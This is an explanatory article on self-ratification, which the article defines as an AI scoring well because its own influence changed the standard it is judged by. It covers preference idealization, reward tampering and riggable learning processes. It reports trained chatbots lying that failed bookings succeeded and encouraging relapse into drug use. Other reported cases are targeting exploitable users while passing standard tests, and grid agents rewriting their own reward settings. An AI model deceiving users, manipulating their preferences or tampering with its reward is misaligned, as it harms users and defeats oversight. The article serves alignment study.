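# Judging an AI by idealized rather than current preferences as a defence against manipulation

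## How an AI can win approval by changing the person who approves

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, and it most often measures success by approval. Developers ask people to rate a chatbot's answers and train later versions to get better ratings, and the recommender systems behind video sites and social media learn from what their users click. A known weakness of this measure is that an AI someone uses every day can change what they want, so a system can win approval either by doing what people want or by getting them to want what it does. One proposed defence is to judge the AI by *idealized preferences*, meaning what a person would want after good reflection, with full information and without undue influence.

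Judging an AI by someone's preferences means scoring its conduct against a chosen set of preferences, called the *standard*. The standard is usually the person's *current preferences*, meaning what they want or approve of at the moment of judging, however they came to want it. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer expresses a current preference, and it counts the same whether the user has held the view behind it for thirty years or picked it up from the chatbot ten minutes earlier. *Self-ratification* occurs when an AI scores well because its own influence changed the standard.

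*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics on how preferences form, and rejects the idea that people have a fixed list of wants that a careful survey could record. People have passing urges, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person and broad values, and these can conflict. They also change with age, hunger and company. Even the way a question is put affects the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. An AI in regular use will therefore affect what people want whether or not anyone intends it, and some of that influence is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The influence becomes self-ratification when the system's score depends on the preferences it has changed.

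### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a toy case of this problem to illustrate a formal model of changing preferences. Bob uses an AI system that chooses what he sees. At each step, it can show him conspiracy material or leave him alone. Seeing the material once makes him a conspiracy theorist. He remains one until the system leaves him alone, and then he returns to his earlier views.

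At first, Bob scores each showing of the material at −100, and he wants not to be shown it even if he later becomes a believer. Once he believes, he scores each showing at +100, and he wants the showings to continue even if he later loses his faith. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero throughout.

If Bob's preferences at each step determine the AI's score, the first showing scores −100 because it reaches the original Bob, and each later showing scores 100 because it reaches a believer. The total over *n* steps is 100 × (*n* − 2). This is 0 over two steps, the same as leaving him alone, but 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that picks the plan with the highest total will therefore convert Bob whenever there are at least three steps. It doesn't have to favour conspiracy theories to do so, because Bob's state of mind is one more feature of the environment that affects the total,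 like the time of day or the length of a video.

Scoring by Bob's final preferences gives a worse result, even though people often judge an experience better in hindsight. By the end Bob is a believer, and he gives +100 to every showing, including the one his earlier self hated. This removes the initial penalty, so converting him raises the AI's score from the first step.

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob, scored by his preferences of the moment | Convert Bob, scored by his final preferences |
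|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

Existing systems approximate both ways of scoring. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over a long period come close to scoring by preferences of the moment, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers comes closer to scoring by final preferences, because the raters judge the answers after being affected by them.

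Building systems that look only one step ahead would protect Bob, because conversion under momentary scoring is rewarded only from the third step. But it would not protect readers from clickbait, because a misleading headline earns its click at once and the loss of trust comes later. In that case, looking further ahead stops the system from doing harm. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every reward for influencing people.

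The paper answers some objections to the example. A defender of momentary scoring can say that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. That reply makes two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that one point of the original Bob's disgust weighs the same as one point of the believer's pleasure, and that a life is worth the sum of its moments. Another critic might say that if the original Bob minds so much, he should have put his loss at 1,000 for a ten-step run. But then the believer could raise his own figure too, and the increases would never stop.

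A deeper difficulty is that the scores alone can't explain what is wrong with converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired and is glad of them when she is energized. Her scores and the rules for how she changes are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the trainer. The objection to converting Bob therefore depends on a view about whether Bob before the change or Bob after it is fit to judge.

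### Why sincere approval is harder to catch than a lie

The converted Bob sincerely approves. A deceived person's approval is also sincere in a way, but it depends on a fact that somebody can check. Suppose a booking assistant tells a customer that her flight is confirmed when the booking has failed. An auditor can compare the message with the log, which records the failure, then show the customer the log and ask whether she still approves. Even without an audit, she will find out by the time she tries to board.

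These checks do little in Bob's case. He will still approve, perhaps gratefully, after seeing a complete record of what the system did to him, and he will give the same answer next month as long as the material keeps coming. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on freshly collected preferences does not help once a person has settled into the new state, because he will ask to stay there. Detecting the problem requires comparing Bob with the man he would have been without the system, who cannot be surveyed.

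Another of their examples shows how undramatic this can be. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximize her later satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. When she later asks for fast food, it orders the food and soothes her, which it could do without saying anything false. Alice ends up satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

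Real cases will often mix false beliefs with changed preferences. Conspiracy material is full of falsehoods, which a fact-checker could catch, but the changes in what Bob enjoys and cares about would remain.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show that training on approval can readily produce manipulative behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model that is very small by present standards. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long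 and started from about 128,000 different situations across four kinds of use.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. As a therapist, the model began encouraging users who wanted to go back to drugs, theft or violence. When asked about politics, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool kept failing, it told customers that the booking had gone through.

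In the remaining setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the users went ahead. The simulation then had these users enjoy it, which raised their ratings for the rest of the conversation. This setting is the closest to Bob's case, because the model helped put users in the state in which they approved of it. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic. The other three settings mostly rewarded the model for exploiting users' existing taste for agreement or their ignorance of what the booking tool had done.

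In the therapy setting, the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish it from the original model.

The researchers also tried having a second AI model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, once the filter kept lying from being rewarded, the assistant stopped lying and began to change what customers wanted. It talked them out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

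All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how real people rate conversations that distort their judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Who's in Charge?*, using data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, take over their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary.

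To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 560,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were positive. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than that, for all three kinds of distortion.

The researchers then looked at the smaller group of conversations in which the text suggested that harm had occurred. Ratings fell well below average where users had adopted the chatbot's value judgments or had acted on its words against their own values. Many of those who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, such as that they were the target of an elaborate surveillance plot.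 Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most expressed continued belief and no regret.

That contrast looks much like the difference between a customer who discovers a lie and a converted Bob, but some of it comes from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. It identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people likely to click thumbs-up. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sober answer.

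The data also don't show that Claude changed what these users wanted. Most of them came looking for confirmation or instructions, and Anthropic describes people voluntarily handing over their judgment and Claude complying. This finding is narrower than self-ratification, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because a conversation can damage a person's judgment and earn that person's approval. When the damage is a false belief, the person may still approve after it is done.

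How much such ratings shape later models depends on how developers use them. Developers commonly train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of several answers people would favour, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of troubling ones. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the tilt in the raw ratings, but it also did little to reduce troubling answers.

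In one example from Sharma and colleagues, an exhausted user who has eaten nothing by early afternoon asks the chatbot to just decide what to do next. The preference model gave 0.84 to a series of brisk orders and −0.14 to an answer that offered much the same advice but left the choice to the user. It is hard to call the user's wish unreasonable, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

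A person's current approval is therefore a poor guide when the AI has most changed that person. Holding the AI to the preferences the person had at the start solves this problem only in some cases. It works for the original Bob, since he scores every showing at −100 and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first meets him, the same rule gives the system reason to keep him one, and to draw him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed Charlie's starting preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later question them.

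The proposal is to judge the AI by what Bob would want if he reflected well, knew the relevant facts and had nobody steering him towards an answer. The final standard would not be his preferences from before the AI influenced him or the ones he has afterwards.

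## What it means to idealize a person's preferences

"What Bob would want after good reflection" picks out a definite set of preferences only once we specify an *idealization procedure*, a rule that turns the actual Bob into a reflective one by fixing what he learns, how he thinks it over and when he stops. Two sensible-sounding procedures can give different answers about whether he should see the conspiracy material.

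### The choices inside a procedure

Designers have to decide whose preferences count. They could consult only Bob, or also the relatives affected by his new opinions.

They also have to choose a *starting point*, which is the person as they are at a given date and in a given condition, whom the procedure takes as its input. The original Bob hates the material that Bob the believer loves. People reflect by applying what they already care about to new facts, so these two could both reflect without error and still disagree.

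Idealizing Bob's preferences also means deciding what knowledge and experience to add. Facts about whether the theories are true and how the AI picked what he saw are obvious candidates. It is harder to decide whether to add the experience of believing the theories. The original Bob has never believed them, so someone defending the Bob who does can object that the original is condemning something he hasn't tried. But giving him that experience vividly enough to answer the objection might convert him in the process.

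Bob could reflect alone or argue with friends and critics. He could consider all his desires, or exclude the ones he wishes he didn't have. The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop, because Bob might turn against the material after a week of reading, return to it after a year of learning about real government cover-ups, and lose interest after ten years. A rule that let him stop as soon as he felt satisfied would let the believer stop immediately, since he already feels satisfied.

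### Full-information accounts and the ideal adviser

Philosophers and economists worked on most of these choices long before anyone applied them to AI. They wanted to explain what is good for a person by what that person wants, but people want things that turn out badly for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. The usual remedy is a *full-information account*, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew what each option would really be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, and lists Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among its later defenders.

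In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from *informed preferences*, which the person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. For Harsanyi, a drug addict who decides after careful thought that he wants to quit has an informed preference for quitting, even if he keeps giving in. Harsanyi also accepts that if an addict decides just as carefully to keep taking the drug, that is his informed preference.

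The addict who carries on resembles Bob the believer. If Bob watches because he thinks the videos expose a real plot, he makes the same sort of mistake as Ron. But he may know that much of the material is false, love it anyway, and endorse the habit after careful thought. Harsanyi sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. Bob's taste need not be either of these. Harsanyi's account also uses only a person's present preferences, so once the AI has converted Bob, his original disgust no longer counts.

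In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt focused on the process of idealization. He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this confuses deliberation with conditioning. It argues that the therapy retrains old associations, and so separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

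The objection is stronger when somebody has been trying to shape the desires. Repeated exposure is also how an AI might have formed Bob's taste in the first place. Brandt says a desire is irrational only to the extent that the exercise "would actually diminish it", so a taste that the AI had instilled deeply enough to survive the exercise would not count as irrational.

Full-information accounts also face the problem that a fully informed person may want odd things for himself. He has no use for a guidebook, for example, because he already knows everything in it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by treating the informed person as an adviser to his actual self. The adviser is the same person with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. He says what he would want himself to want if he were back in his actual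 self's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. His adviser, "Lonnie-Plus", knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking them.

An adviser of this kind could warn Bob against something Bob enjoys, because he would know how Bob acquired the taste and how the habit will harm him. But he advises Bob as Bob is now, so if Bob has already replaced his old friends with fellow believers, the adviser might conclude that leaving would now hurt him more than staying. For Railton, what is good for someone at a given time depends on facts about the person and his circumstances at that time, so an AI that changes those facts can change the advice.

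Railton also saw that idealizing a person may disturb what one is trying to measure. The new knowledge could change the adviser so much that he can't set his own desires aside when he thinks about his former self. Railton points out that ordinary surveys have a similar problem, since reflecting on one's preferences can shift them. He thinks this justifies caution about claims of what is good for someone, but not general scepticism.

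### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied idealization to the question of what goal to give an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky did not trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt, so he proposed that the AI predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that prediction. This is an early example of a design in which an AI works out a hypothetical person's judgment.

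Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew. In the full proposal, people would not only know more but also think faster, and so find better ways of getting what they want. They would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, then his volition does not include the murder. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

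Yudkowsky would count the preferences of everyone alive, taken together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and keep options open where they diverge. He preferred this to extrapolating each person separately, partly because an infant's individual volition might not include becoming an adult, and that of someone with Alzheimer's disease might not include recovering. Nearly everyone else would want those things for them.

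Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain to the present person, and he sets no fixed point at which reflection stops. At a short distance, the person would agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. He tentatively suggests that distant wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it.

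He would not let people treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should take the matter no further, because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too ready to interfere for someone's own good.

Under the proposal, the AI should take into account only the desires that people would want it to take into account. In Bob's case, the result still depends on which Bob the AI consults, because the original Bob would ask it to ignore any taste for conspiracy theories he later picked up, while the believer would ask it to include that taste. Yudkowsky starts from people as they are when the AI begins its work, including the effects of any earlier influences. He also noticed that the AI's output would help shape the future it was trying to predict, and he had not yet worked out how to stop this from becoming an endless loop.

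### Deciding which influences distort

Ron, Lonnie and Fred each lack a fact, and nobody has tried to change what they want. The accounts were mainly designed for cases like these. Railton says that the wants he hopes to correct often reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration", and Harsanyi mentions incorrect, missing or neglected information. Yudkowsky covers more problems, including hatred and self-deception, and says the AI might leave some social influences out of the extrapolation, such as a search for the most appealing trash television.

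Giving Bob the missing facts would undo the effect of a lie, but it might not undo a change in what he enjoys. To also resist the manipulation of tastes and loyalties, an idealization procedure has to distinguish influences that distort a person's values from those that merely form them.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, shows how hard it is to decide which experiences a person's idealized self should have had. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it she may call it brainwashing, and afterwards she would call it a more compelling vision of life. Should her idealized self have read it? If there were an independent truth about what she ought to value, the answer would depend on whether the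 novel led her towards that truth. But if her idealized preferences are what make things valuable for her, she has no such truth to check the idealization against.

Carlsmith considers the idea that an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything would fail this test, as would an AI that could just as easily have made someone love stamp collecting instead. But people's attachment to their home towns would also fail, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. And a novel that can turn readers into egoists, but into nothing else, would pass.

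Another test could be whether a person would give up a preference after learning where it came from. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. This test detects only influences that stop working once the person knows about them, so it doesn't detect the influence on Bob the believer, who would still approve after learning how the AI converted him.

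Designers could apply the test to the original Bob instead, and he would reject the taste. But this wouldn't help if Bob was already a believer when he first met the AI, perhaps because a persistent uncle had persuaded him. To rule out the uncle's influence but keep a good teacher's, designers have to say what the uncle did wrong, for example that he played on Bob's fears or cut him off from people who disagreed. These criteria are usable, but each depends on a view about how people ought to come by their values.

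### Why prefer idealized desires at all?

*Subjectivists* ground value in desire, so they hold that something is good for Bob because he wants it. Yet most of them appeal to what an improved Bob would want instead of what he actually wants. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether they can justify this idealization.

He compares idealizing a person's preferences to looking after a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because there is a correct time and a better watch will track it more reliably. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch read, this reason for servicing it would disappear. Similarly, improving Bob makes sense if it helps him detect what is good for him. But that assumes the thing is good for him independently of his desires, which subjectivists deny.

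Sobel describes the other defences of idealization that Enoch considers. Subjectivists could say that idealized desires give more believable verdicts about what is good for people. Enoch replies that many theories could match the verdicts we want, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily put more trust in well-informed desires. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume there is an independent truth to discover. He concedes that his argument does not count against subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel regards this as a large concession, since many prominent defenders of idealization had that kind of revision in mind.

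Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is quite different from the one she would get. With accurate information, her desire would be about the actual marriage. The idealizing procedure has to get an independent fact right, namely what the marriage would be like, but that fact leaves open whether the marriage would be good.

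He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. These precautions make sense even if she has no correct favourite apart from how the flavours strike her.

Sobel also disputes Enoch's claim that actual desires are the natural choice for a subjectivist. Enoch's reason for the claim is that a person's good must not be alien to that person. But people rarely feel alienated from a dish just because they haven't yet discovered they like it, and travellers happily ask locals where to eat. People may feel more alienated from some of their actual desires. Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Other philosophers think an account of welfare needs no idealization; *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information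 Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) names Lin as one of them.

Even if Sobel is right, his argument gives only partial protection against manipulation. It covers deception, because if Bob wants the videos because he wrongly thinks they expose a plot, he wants something the videos don't provide. But it does not cover a change of taste. Bob the believer knows what it is like to watch as a believer and the original Bob doesn't, so by Sobel's measure the original Bob may be the less informed of the two. Perhaps no single Bob could know both experiences. Sobel himself has argued that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses from experience, because after one or two they could no longer have a first. A critic might say that tasting ice cream reveals a liking the person already had, while the AI gave Bob a new one. That may be true, but the value of accurate information does not explain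 why the difference should matter.

Subjectivists could instead appeal to how people want their desires to change. Most people would presumably object to a machine that altered their desires to raise its own score. That objection is itself a desire, so subjectivists can give it weight without assuming that anything has value independent of what people want. This appeal protects the original Bob, but the believer he becomes can make the same appeal to protect his new tastes. To ask which of them a wiser Bob would favour, we first need an account of what makes him wiser. Yudkowsky makes this point with the nonsense word "flongy", since nobody can ask what definition of it they would choose if they were flongier.

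The purpose of the standard gives a firmer reason to resist manipulation, one that doesn't assume an independent truth about value. Suppose a factory pays its workers by the hour, and one of them can move the hands of the clock. The owner has good reason to hang the clock out of reach, even if factory time is just whatever the clock shows. Similarly, someone who believes that Bob's good depends entirely on Bob's desires can refuse to judge an AI by desires that the AI produced, because that test can't distinguish serving Bob from changing what he wants.

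However, this does not give a subjectivist enough reason to use idealized preferences, because a record of Bob's ignorant and confused preferences from the day before he met the AI would be just as safe from its influence. Sobel's argument gives a reason to correct the ignorance, but it doesn't settle whether to start from a man whose uncle had already converted him. That requires a judgment about which ways of forming values are good. People who believe in an independent truth about value can try to base the judgment on that truth. Carlsmith thinks everyone else has to make it for themselves, since their hypothetical selves have only as much authority as they choose to give them.

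## When an AI cannot change the standard it is judged by

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out what it would take to make an AI unable to change the standard it is judged by. They study systems that must find out what to aim for while they are already acting, for example by asking people. The standard is a *reward function*, a rule that scores any complete record of what a system did and saw. A system that is learning this rule while also trying to score well under it may do better by steering the learning towards a rule that is easy to satisfy.

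In Arbital's *User maximization*, Yudkowsky's version of the warning is against making the user a variable in the quantity an AI maximizes. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions can vary, the AI can raise that probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. Fixing the instructions, for example to those the user gave yesterday, removes this option, so the AI has to carry them out.

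### Two causal graphs

Armstrong and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow runs from the AI's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to each action it takes, and another runs from the environment to each thing it observes. The actions and observations together make up the *history*. One arrow runs from the history to the final score, and another runs from the history to the reward function, which also has an arrow to the score. The AI's choices therefore affect the score both through what happens, as they should, and through the rule for grading it.

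A second graph shows the arrangement they would prefer. The arrow into the reward function comes from the environment instead of the history. The AI's actions still affect what happens, and it still learns something about the standard from its observations, but no chain of arrows leads from its policy to the standard. "Environment" here means the background facts that determine how the world would respond to each action, such as what a person would answer if asked, and not the AI's surroundings, which its actions do change.

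Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use similar graphs to test whether an AI has a motive to interfere with something. The AI can have a motive to influence a quantity as a means to reward only if that quantity lies on a chain of arrows from one of the AI's decisions to its reward. Such a chain doesn't guarantee a motive, since an AI that gets the maximum reward whatever it does has nothing to gain by interfering.

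The running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward settings mistakenly favour rocks. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past them, but the agent can avoid the user. It can also change the settings itself by standing on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes its reward changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

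*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a system that looks only one step ahead, with an overseer's approval standing in for the later consequences. Such a system has no motive to control later states or rewards, but it may still have a motive to influence the approval, because its action still leads to it.

Interfering with the way people train or correct a reward function is often called *feedback tampering*. Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots learned to exploit simulated users, would reserve that term for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what users value. They call their own finding *feedback gaming*, because they found it more natural to say that the chatbots had exploited flaws in the users' ratings. Self-ratification is tampering in this narrower sense. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the agents of the time mostly could not tamper seriously with their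 rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cited evidence of weak forms of reward tampering by leading models, in scenarios that researchers had engineered to allow it.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two graphs with a child choosing between banking and medicine. She will ask one parent and treat the answer as what she should aim for. Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward function gives her 10 points and the doctor function gives her 1, whichever parent she asks. Each parent might give either answer, so there are four possible worlds. The example varies only her beliefs about her parents and keeps her way of learning the same.

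Suppose she knows that her parents agree, and thinks that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely to be their shared view. The right career then depends on a fact that was settled before she opened her mouth. Whichever parent she asks, she finds out that fact and does nothing to change it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process of this kind *uninfluenceable*, and define it by the equation

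ρ(*R* | *h*) = Σ η(*R* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*), summed over every possible world *w*.

The left side is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function *R* after history *h*. On the right, η(*R* | *w*) is the probability that *R* is the correct reward function in world *w*, and P(*w* | *h*) is the probability that the AI is in world *w*, given what it has done and seen. The history affects the right side only as evidence about which world the AI is in. A process is uninfluenceable if some η makes the equation true for every reward function and every history. In the child's case, η gives "banker" in the world where both parents would say banker, and "doctor" in the world where both would say doctor.

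Now suppose she knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor. By choosing whom to ask, she chooses her career, and asking teaches her nothing. This process is *riggable*. To define the term, let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions after history *h*, each weighted by its probability ρ(*R* | *h*). Then take the average of that over everything that might happen under a policy π, starting from the history so far, *g*:

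Σ P(*h* | *g*, π) × *e*(*h*), summed over every complete history *h*.

A process is *unriggable* if this result is the same for every policy, whatever the history so far, and riggable otherwise. The child with the disagreeing parents gets the banker function if she asks her mother and the doctor function if she asks her father, so her process is riggable.

In the remaining case, she has no idea what either parent will say and thinks all four worlds equally likely. Asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable, but it is still not uninfluenceable. In one of the four worlds, her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If she asks her mother and hears "banker", she settles on banking with certainty, even though she could be in this world. The equation therefore holds only if banking is the correct career in this world. By the same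 reasoning, if she asks her father and hears "doctor", medicine must be the correct career in this world. Banking and medicine can't both be correct, so no η satisfies the equation.

| What the child believes | Expected result of asking her mother | Expected result of asking her father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Uninfluenceable, and so unriggable |
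| All four combinations are equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker, her father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The requirement that a process be unriggable adapts a familiar rule about evidence, that nobody can reasonably expect new evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. For example, someone who already knows that tomorrow's news will convince them of something should be convinced today. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, proposed that an AI's beliefs about what is right should obey the same rule, and called this "conservation of expected ethics".

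*Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, shows how easily a process can look like learning while breaking the rule. Someone has tossed a coin and left it on a rock. An AI starts by giving heads and tails equal probability, then visits the rock and updates on what it last sees there. An AI that turns the coin to heads before looking also fits this description.

A small change to a system can let it change the standard it is judged by. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that admits users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. The bot can safely search for users and ask them for the password, since whether they know it is a fact about them. But once the bot can talk to them freely, it can earn its reward by telling them the password while nominally asking for it.

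### Losing on every standard

A riggable process can lead an AI to do things that are bad by every standard it might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues return to the child whose mother will say banker and whose father will say doctor, and add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother. The penalty applies whichever career the child ends up in, so asking her mother is worse by both standards. She still asks her mother, because she would get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 point as a doctor.

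Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, the points can be reassigned among the possible reward functions so that the best policy is certain to do worse on all of them than some other policy open to the AI. This never happens with an unriggable process.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a case where the AI raises its score by changing a person. The AI can give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives him the drug, it sees his ecstasy and sincere approval, and concludes that giving heroin was worth 5 points and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, he says no, and it concludes that giving heroin would have been worth −1 and asking was worth 1. Asking is the better action by either standard, so even the drugged man would have preferred it. But the AI drugs him because it compares the 5 points it would get after drugging him with the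 1 it would get after asking.

### Why an unriggable standard can still be turned upside down

An AI cannot shift the standard on average if the process that sets it is unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this condition is too weak. A coin toss decides which side a system will play. On heads it plays White and earns a point if White wins. On tails it plays Black and earns a point if White fails to win. Before the toss, the system can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But if it presses the switch, it will be rewarded for playing badly in every game. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system's best policy is to press the switch.

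Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment that may help some patients and harm others but has zero effect on average, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reverse is almost true. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, defined on a suitable set of possible worlds, under which the AI expects the same observations to follow the same actions and the average reward function after each complete history is the same. The AI's expected score depends only on these two things, so its best policy is the same too. Each world specifies a response to every possible sequence of actions, and the matching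 process exists because there are usually far more such worlds than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in assigning a reward function to each world.

For the child who has no idea what either parent will say, the matching process uses an equal mixture of the two reward functions wherever her parents disagree. Where both would say banker, it uses one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which no parent would recognize as advice. If her mother says banker, her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two assignments average out to exactly the banker function.

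The theorem doesn't fix the chess player's behaviour either. It covers the chess player only if the set of worlds includes some in which the coin lands differently depending on whether the system pressed the switch. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the set may have to include such "impossible" environments. The best policy is unchanged, so the system still presses the switch and throws the game.

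The difference between the two properties also matters when the AI learns something new. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* compares the child's predicament with a "ghost" scenario, in which a single hidden fact fixes the answer she will hear, whichever parent she asks. Each history is as likely as when she has no idea what either parent will say. But the ghost scenario stays uninfluenceable when extra information arrives, because learning the answer early doesn't let her change it. With two real parents, someone might tell her that her mother favours banking and her father medicine, and she can then choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

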